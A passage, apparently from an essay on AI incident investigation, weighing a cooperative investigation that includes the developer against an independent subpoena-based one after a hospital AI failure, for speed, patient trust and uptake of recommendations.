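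These timings are guesses, and any comparison rests on judgement, because nobody has investigated the same AI incident both ways. The first version would almost certainly be faster and would probably explain the technical fault better. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach a similar view in an invented case about a financial firm's AI assistant. The developer can link the fault to the assistant's training data with high confidence, while a regulator that sees only the assistant's outputs can draw only a low-confidence conclusion. But the second version would probably reveal more about what the developer's managers knew.

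Patients would be more likely to believe the second report, since the developer's staff had no part in producing it. Having a patients' group on the team would make the first report more credible, but still less so than the second. The developer would probably adopt more of the first report's recommendations, because its own engineers had helped establish the facts and could start on a repair within weeks. It might resist recommendations about its managers just as much in both cases.

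On balance, the first version would serve the hospital's patients better, provided that the investigator also sent the second version's demand for test results on the first day. A developer can be a party to the investigation and still have to obey a subpoena. If the investigator found that the developer's engineers had hidden the failed test, it could remove them from the team and rely on compulsion alone.
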